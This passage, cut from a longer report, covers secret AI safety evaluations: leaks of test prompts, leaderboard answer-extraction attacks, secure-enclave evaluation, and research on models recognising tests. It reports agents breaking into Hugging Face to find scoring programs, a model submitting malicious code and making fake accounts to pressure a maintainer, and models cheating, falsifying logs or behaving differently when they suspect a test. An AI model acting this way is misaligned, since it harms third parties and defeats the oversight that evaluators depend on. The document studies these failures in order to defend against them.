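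A no-logging contract probably deters a developer's staff from collecting test prompts on purpose. It is less reliable against accidents, since one forgotten copy could put the prompts into a later training run.

Safety evaluators cannot easily pass as ordinary customers either. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. It expects that sending thousands of such requests through an ordinary account would trigger developers' abuse detection systems, so it makes agreements with developers to let its prompts through. These agreements probably make it easy for a developer to identify the test prompts.

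Some evaluators accept the risk of a leak and use questions whose exposure they can tolerate. ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has both a "semi-private" set of puzzles and a fully private one. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set because they expected that using a commercial API might expose the puzzles.

An evaluator can close this channel completely by running the model on its own machines. That is easy when the developer has published the model's weights, but developers of proprietary models almost never share theirs. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

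### Scores that give away the answers

An evaluator can reveal secret test answers just by reporting scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants get the questions but not the answers. They submit their own answers, see their score on a public leaderboard, and can then try again.

If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the scores are exact, a contestant can change one answer at a time and watch whether the score goes up or down. About 100 submissions would reveal the answers to 100 questions. Blum and Hardt describe another attack that works even if the scores are slightly rounded. The contestant submits random guesses, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote among the rest. An invented example with five questions shows how this works:

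| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Guess A | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Guess B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Guess C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Guess D (discarded) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Majority of A, B and C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The contestant now has four right answers without knowing anything about the subject. On a longer test, each submission reveals less, but a contestant can combine many of them. With 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random submissions would be enough to build a list of answers that is about 61% correct. The same method would score 50% on new questions, so the leaderboard score would be 11 points too high.

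Kaggle's main defense was to limit how often contestants could submit. It also rounded scores to five decimal places, but that was too fine to stop the attack, which works if scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt propose a different rule, called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example, the contestant would see a score of 3 after every guess, including D, and would not know which one to discard. Under Kaggle's rule, the error in the leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k. Under the Ladder, it is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second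 by about 1.26.

The Ladder is weaker against a contestant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the amount of test data needed to keep the error within ε at roughly M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. If a contestant has ten accounts instead of one, the organizer therefore needs ten times as much data to keep the error within the same limit.

Contestants may rarely exploit scores this way in practice. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and found that the leading entries did about as well on 8,400 separate examples as on the leaderboard. They suggest that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new attempt clearly beats their last are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

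A withheld safety test should leak more slowly than a Kaggle contest because the developer, unlike a Kaggle contestant, does not have the questions. The developer can submit another version of the model and see whether the overall result changes, but cannot change the answer to just one question. Coarse results slow the leak further. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of five grades from Poor to Excellent. A model gets a "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system, so most small changes to a model do not affect its grade.

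MLCommons also runs an online practice test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private scoring program as the official test, and closely approximates the official result. Developers may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. If a developer could take the practice test as often as it liked and see detailed scores, it would learn far more than it could from the published grades. A submission limit or a rule like the Ladder would therefore be most useful for the practice test.

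### People who have seen the questions

Exam organizers have dealt with leaks for much longer than AI evaluators have. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computer version of the GRE, an admission exam for American graduate schools, and they memorized many of its questions. The exam chose each question from a limited pool, based on how well the candidate had done so far, so later candidates were likely to get some of the same questions. ETS, which runs the exam, temporarily suspended the computer version and sued Kaplan.

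Adaptive exams are especially vulnerable to leaks because the software repeatedly picks the questions that reveal most about a candidate. Test makers respond by limiting each question's exposure rate, the share of candidates who see it. In one common method, the software picks the best question but uses it only with a certain probability. If it would pick a question for 60% of candidates and the limit is 20%, it uses the question one time in three and otherwise moves on to another. The limit also determines how large the question pool must be. If each candidate answers 30 questions and the limit is 20%, the pool needs at least 150 questions, since 30 is 20% of 150.

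An exposure limit protects the exam against one candidate telling another what was on it, but not against an organized group. If 20 people each see a random fifth of the pool and remember all of it, together they will have 1 − 0.8^20, or almost 99%, of the questions. Even if each remembers only a quarter of what they saw, they will have about 64%. Test makers therefore also have to replace the questions from time to time.

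An AI developer receives the evaluator's questions whenever its model is tested, so it doesn't need people to memorize them. If an evaluator draws a random fifth of its pool for each test, a developer will have received about half of the pool after three tests and 89% after ten. The evaluator can slow this down by tracking which questions it has sent to each developer, because a question that one developer has seen is still new to the others. Suppose 12 developers each release four models a year and the evaluator uses 1,000 questions per test. Using new questions for every test would take 48,000 a year. Making sure only that no developer gets the same question twice would take 4,000, provided that developers don't share them.

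Leaks can also come from the evaluator's side. AILuminate's prompt writers worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that designed the benchmark. This was sensible because researchers from Google, Meta and other developers helped create the benchmark. A developer can also get access by funding a test, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

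MLCommons now wants more people to write prompts, including volunteers from its member organizations and authenticated members of the public. It expects them to produce more varied prompts than the contractors who wrote the first version, but each new writer could also leak prompts. If 200 people write prompts and each has a 1% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Any one leak would do little damage if writers saw only their own prompts. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, which would help it trace a leak.

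### Models that look for the answers

Several evaluators have found that models with internet access sometimes search for a test's answers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks went further and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program would judge them, not to steal the expected answers, which they could already produce.

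The incident therefore counts as a leak only in part, as an attempt to discover hidden scoring rules. The two motives overlapped. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites METR's tally of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for the scoring program or information about it, and 89 for a solution to their task or records from a private dataset. An evaluator who tests capable agents has to protect the answers and the scoring program from the model as well as from its developer, and a contract with the developer does not protect them from the model.

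### Replacing questions before they wear out

An evaluator who expects leaks can keep writing new questions. IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* describes LiveXiv, a benchmark that adds charts and tables from new scientific papers every month. A leaked question does little harm if the evaluator replaces it before a developer can train on it. Safety evaluators cannot collect new questions as easily, because few people publish realistic requests for help with violent crimes.

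Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Both sets have 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons published a tenth of the practice set and gives developers the rest on request, but keeps the official set confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can move into the official set.

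Because the division was random, MLCommons can check whether a model was trained on the practice prompts by comparing its results on the two sets, much as Scale AI's researchers did with GSM8K and GSM1k. MLCommons can use the reserve prompts to check the official set in the same way. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the official prompts and 2% of 1,000 reserve prompts. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance. Detecting a smaller gap would require more reserve prompts.

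MLCommons also keeps the scoring program secret. The program combines several language models that classify each answer as safe or unsafe. A developer who had the program could use it to block every chatbot answer it would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still giving whatever harmful answers the program fails to recognize.

In April 2026, MLCommons announced that it would replace prompts when measurements showed that they were wearing out, instead of on fixed dates. It is adapting item response theory, which exam makers use to measure how well each question works. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a system passes an item is

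P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For AILuminate, θ would be the system's safety, *b* the prompt's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. If a prompt leaks and every developer trains on it, all systems will pass it and *a* will fall toward zero. But *a* will also fall if all systems have become safer, so MLCommons would need unused prompts to tell which had happened.

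Each defense leaves some channels open:

| Defense | What it stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | Deliberate collection of prompts, if the developer honors it | Prompts that the developer stores by accident or in secret |
| Submission limits, coarse grades or the Ladder | Working out the test from repeated scores | The prompts themselves |
| New or generated questions | Training on questions from earlier tests | The general type of question |
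| Running the model on the evaluator's machines | The developer seeing the prompts | Scores, and leaks by the evaluator's staff |

Running the model on the evaluator's own machines protects the prompts best, but developers of proprietary models will rarely agree to it. A secure enclave offers similar protection without giving the evaluator the weights.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

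An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer could not read the memory even after removing it from the machine.

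Even if a test is encrypted, a program inside the enclave could send the questions to the developer, so the evaluator has to check which software the enclave is running. It does this through attestation. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip then signs a report containing all the hashes and a number the evaluator has just supplied, which shows that the report is new. The evaluator sends its questions only if the signature is valid, the number is correct, and the hashes match those of the software it agreed to.

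A matching hash is meaningful only if the evaluator knows what the software does. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who builds it from the published code gets the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can run this check on the lowest layers, such as the chip's internal code, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

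In an evaluation, both sides may have code they want to hide. A developer's code for running a model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can approve code it has not read because that code cannot leak the questions.

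### The double-blind pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they used GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI had released in 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. The test consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset, so no real secrets were at stake. Bucknall and colleagues note that the setup revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

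The 2026 pilot involved real secrets on both sides. It used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies as the fastest and cheapest model in its family at its release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

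First, one party rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company. That party can shut the enclave down but has no other special powers. Both parties check the signed report of the enclave's software. The developer then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, each through an encrypted connection. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. They agree in advance who will receive the results.

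In AVERI's run, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them. Google received a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research, and nobody published a safety score for the model. Google did not see the answers in Singapore's run either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Answers need the same protection as prompts because they often repeat or imply the question. The confidential report could also reveal a little if it described the prompts on which the model failed.

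The enclave ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. *Double Blind Evals* reports a computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA engineers, not from measurements in the pilot. The researchers found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. They hope evaluators can eventually rely on a standard check, much as people rely on the lock icon in a web browser.

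### How much the pilot protected the prompts

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper reports three gaps that make this less certain.

Some of Google's code for running Gemini stayed closed because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the program that checks blacked-out code could not cover all of it either. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this.

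Outsiders also could not fully verify the enclave's operating system. Its code is open and outside experts have validated the build process, but Google uses private signing keys in that process, so nobody else can build an identical copy and compare the hashes.

Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. Evaluators would normally find this easy to believe, because a cloud company has little reason to care about their questions, but Google also owned the model that AVERI was testing.

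None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. The pilot gave good protection against the most likely kind of leak, in which a developer's ordinary systems store prompts and someone later trains on them by mistake. It gave weaker protection against a developer willing to cheat by tampering with its own cloud services. An evaluator could reduce that risk by renting the enclave from a company that does not compete in AI and having an independent party check the attestation.

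### Tests that enclaves do not yet reach

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on one chip, but the largest models do not. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The chip in the pilot holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require 13 chips. These would have to exchange data over encrypted connections, and the evaluator would need to verify the software on every machine. The researchers say such clusters are their next step.

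Long agent evaluations are even harder to protect. AILuminate sends a model one prompt and scores one answer, whereas an agent may work for hours with a web browser and other programs. The rule that stops hidden code from sending out the prompts would also stop the agent from reaching the web. If the evaluator made an exception, the agent's searches could reveal the task. The evaluator could build a simulated network inside the enclave, but both sides would have to approve much more software. The researchers speculate that the enclave might help with tests of hacking ability, because if a model tried to alter its test environment, the hashes would stop matching and the enclave would shut down.

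Red-teaming and studies of a model's internals are also awkward to run this way. Red-teamers change their approach after each answer, so the parties would have to approve a flexible tool in advance instead of a fixed list of prompts. Researchers who study internals need detailed data about the model, which the developer may consider as sensitive as the weights.

These are some of the evaluations that matter most for the release of a powerful model. For now, evaluators who run them on a proprietary model have to rely on contracts and new tasks, and should assume that the developer may have a copy of any task they have already used. These protections may be enough for a decision about a single release, but not for tracking progress with the same tasks over several years.

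## Whether models recognize tests they have never seen

The fourth premise of the argument for secret, randomized testing is that a model cannot recognize a test it has never seen. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness," and leading models now show it often enough that evaluators cannot rely on this premise. It is less clear how much this awareness changes the models' behavior.

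### Remembering a test and recognizing one

Keeping test items secret can prevent contamination, so that a model doesn't recognize them from its training data. But the model may still infer from the look of an unfamiliar input that it is being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars worked in the second way. American regulators measured emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

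The software recognized the form of the test, so hiding the details would have done little. Choosing cars at random would not have helped, because every car of the affected models had the software. A secret schedule of speeds would have removed one clue, but the software could still have detected that nobody was turning the steering wheel while the car was on rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

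Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. Nobody can find out whether it has by reading the model's code, so researchers have to measure recognition indirectly.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model some text and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The paper scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

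*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 37 smaller models with public weights, using 500 of the chat conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 on chat conversations. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07, and letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

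Much of this apparent recognition was only sensitivity to format. Benchmark questions often have lettered options and standard phrasing, which real users seldom write. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second set of 5,733 prompts that included real requests in benchmark format and test questions in casual language. The best score fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508. It correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark-style test questions but almost none of the real requests in the same format. An evaluator could fool a model like this by rewriting the test questions. But the largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may use subtler clues.

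Asking a model what an exercise is for can also create the suspicion that the question is supposed to measure. AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated hacking exercises that were secretly tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. When the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for, the model identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had raised this possibility on its own in only 2% of runs. The 45% figure is closer to what the model could work out if prompted, and the 2% figure is closer to what it considered while deciding what to do.

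### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often this text mentions a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks such mentions over part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. That part rewarded the model for solving hard problems and included no alignment tests. Yet the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

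OpenAI also tracked a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about one in 10,000 of the company's internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about three in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that models do not suspect a test everywhere.

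This method misses cases in which a model recognizes a test without writing that it has. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model had an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of the training stage and o3's release, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or was still thinking about the grader without writing it down.

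Even written remarks can be easy to miss. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be grading it. OpenAI found these terms only after extensive manual review, and a search for "test" would have missed them.

### Probing internal states

A third method is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build what they call a probe, researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates tests from real use. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations point that way.

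Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in telling real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

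Across prompts, probe scores also correlated only weakly with the model's remarks about testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction. An evaluator who reads only the model's reasoning could therefore miss much of what the model represents internally.

Probes can also overstate how well models recognize tests. Real chats differ from benchmark questions in length, topic and style, so a probe may detect one of those differences rather than recognition of a test. Nayan and colleagues cite research by Devbunova (2026) showing that ordinary probes of this kind mostly track the format of a prompt. A model may also represent a difference internally without using it to decide anything. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get for commercial models.

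### Recognition in recent models

Developers now report evaluation awareness in the system cards they publish with new models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives AISI's test results from the Claude Opus 4.6 card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes Apollo Research's results for that model. The published rates are hard to compare because evaluators counted different things in different tests.

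| Model | What evaluators counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct identification of tests | 80% | O'Brien |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model disclosed that it knew | 2.3% | O'Brien |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Remarks about an alignment test, in Apollo's tests | 43% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Signs of awareness, in two AISI sabotage tests | 3.2% and 9% | OpenAI |
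| Claude Mythos 5 | Remarks about an alignment test, in AISI's hacking scenarios | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Statements that tool results were fabricated, in the same scenarios | 89% | Järviniemi and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher rate of correct identification than its predecessor (80% versus 72%) but a lower rate of disclosure (2.3% versus 11%). Evaluators who read only what the models volunteered would have concluded that awareness was disappearing.

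Apollo's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is ambiguous in the same way, because Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint or that its awareness might be less visible. Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often misunderstood what a test was for. In one test for sandbagging, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

Apollo could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model showed awareness of being tested and partly because time was short. Apollo received one early version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In preliminary testing, it found no severe misalignment but many remarks about being tested. Apollo did not believe it could gain much evidence either way "without substantial further experiments",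 according to its statement as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. The usual quick check, running the tests and counting the bad results, was no longer informative.

Other developers' models show evaluation awareness too. Heidari and colleagues cite a report of it from Google as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen as of May 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

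OpenAI repeated the warning in early December 2026. It said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior.

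### Experiments that suppress recognition

A model that recognizes every test might still behave the same way when it isn't being tested. To find out whether recognition affects behavior, researchers have to alter the model's recognition of tests and see whether its behavior changes.

Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's written reasoning to find out whether believing it was being tested changed its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two versions of the experiment. Covert misbehavior rose when the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested, and fell when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. The model's beliefs about testing therefore had some causal effect. Removing the remarks did not always turn good behavior into bad, perhaps because the model had other reasons to behave or because deleting the words left the underlying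 belief in place.

Anthropic reached a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a different method, steering, in which researchers add or subtract a chosen direction in a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic subtracted several directions that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. For some of these directions, the model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more often.

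The second result is weaker evidence because steering is imprecise, and subtracting a direction could make a model less cautious in general as well as less aware of tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites one 2026 study in which unrelated directions suppressed awareness as effectively as purpose-built ones, and another in which the directions for awareness overlapped with those for the user's intentions.

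### Telling a model that it is being tested

A simpler experiment is to announce the test and see whether the model changes its answers. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Telling the models that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points, but raised refusals of harmless requests by only 3.9 points. Telling them that the company logged responses to improve its service raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points, so monitoring alone did not explain the effect.

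An announcement may also work as a hint to be careful. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, with and without an extra line of context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding a line that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and adding a line that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If the models had been behaving well only for the grader, they should have complied more when told the situation was real, but they complied slightly less than when told about the grader.

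Garg and colleagues cite two studies that found small effects. In a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with harmful requests under different apparent conditions. A 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behavior.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, directly compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. Unexpectedly, all six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and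 giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

Zhuang and Aranguri found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They chose 55 harmful requests that often made the model suspect a test, and collected 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it did not mention a test. When it treated the request as a test of its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, it refused 42.6% of the time. When it treated the request as a test of its safety, it refused 79.8% of the time.

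Those figures are only correlations, since some requests may both look more like safety tests and more clearly deserve refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about the request's purpose into the model's reasoning, and the refusal rate shifted by as much as 21.9 points depending on the purpose. Their paper is inconsistent about which purpose led to more refusals, so the experiment is better evidence that the supposed purpose affects refusals than of the direction of the effect.

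The newest model with a comparable result reacted much more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

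A line about a benchmark of agent behavior reveals that there is a test and also hints at what it measures, and Fable 5.2 may be better than earlier models at using the hint. This could explain why the result differs from OpenAI's finding that announcing a test changed little. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's guess about what the evaluator wants matters more than whether it knows it is being tested.

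In capability tests, an evaluator that wants to see the most a model can do should usually tell it what the test measures, because a model that guesses the purpose wrong could score lower. The exception is a model with a reason to sandbag, though when Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly in one test, its accuracy did not drop. In behavior tests, however, stating the purpose would give away the approved answer.

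### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 one of its hacking exercises with internet access, as was then normal. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project's code to accept it. It had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. The attack did no harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

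AISI then investigated whether the model had attacked because it sincerely believed the maintainer was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the exercise from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary, making up to 16 additions with evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

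After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. It still attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

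Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer fictional were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found, from any of the models, favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. This makes counts of remarks about tests harder to interpret, because a model may write that a situation is fake after it has decided to attack.

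AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models had especially low rates: 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

These later models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had improved its models' behavior or their ability to spot the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

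A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it believes its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. A model that suspects an alignment test may instead behave better than it would in real use. The same model can do both, and the two effects do not necessarily cancel out.

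### Where models learn what tests look like

If models learn to recognize tests partly by reading about them, evaluators have a reason for secrecy besides contamination. A paper that describes a typical sabotage scenario would contain no test questions for a model to memorize, but a model trained on it might still recognize a new one.

The best hint that models recognize tests they have never seen comes from the o3 training run. The model used the word "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or testing, and in five of the alignment tests it used the word more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research publishes research on AI safety, so the model probably picked up the association from text about such work. Hobbhahn adds that the model often wrote that it remembered similar tasks, such as choosing between reporting honestly and misreporting, and called them Redwood tasks. It seems to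 have learned to recognize this kind of test, whether or not it had seen the particular examples.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn about tests from documents. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that it adds optional labels called type hints to its code only during evaluations, and that a particular cue always means an evaluation. After further practice at writing type hints in test settings, the model used them more in tests than in real use. But the researchers wrote these documents to produce the effect, and an ordinary research paper is a tiny part of a model's training text.

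Other evidence has several possible explanations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that models absorb discussions of AI safety from the internet, which could shape their beliefs about how AIs are expected to behave. Heidari and colleagues examined successive versions of two open models and found that the models already distinguished tests from real use internally before they were trained to follow instructions. The models could have learned this distinction from descriptions of tests, benchmark questions on the web, or ordinary differences in writing style.

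Models also learn about tests in ways that secrecy about publications cannot prevent. Awareness in the o3 run rose during training on hard problems, where thinking about how a grader works can help a model earn a reward. In a separate, smaller experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed training examples that mentioned testing, but the model still mentioned it more often as training went on.

Researchers could directly test whether descriptions of safety tests help models recognize new ones by training two copies of a model on the same text, with those descriptions removed for one copy. If that copy were worse at recognizing newly written scenarios, the difference would show how much evaluators gain by keeping descriptions out of training data. Until someone runs this experiment, evaluators have some reason to withhold full transcripts and detailed scenario plans, which reveal the most about a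 test's style. They have less reason to hide a test's general purpose, because a capable model can often guess it.

### Secrecy and random draws against a model that recognizes the style

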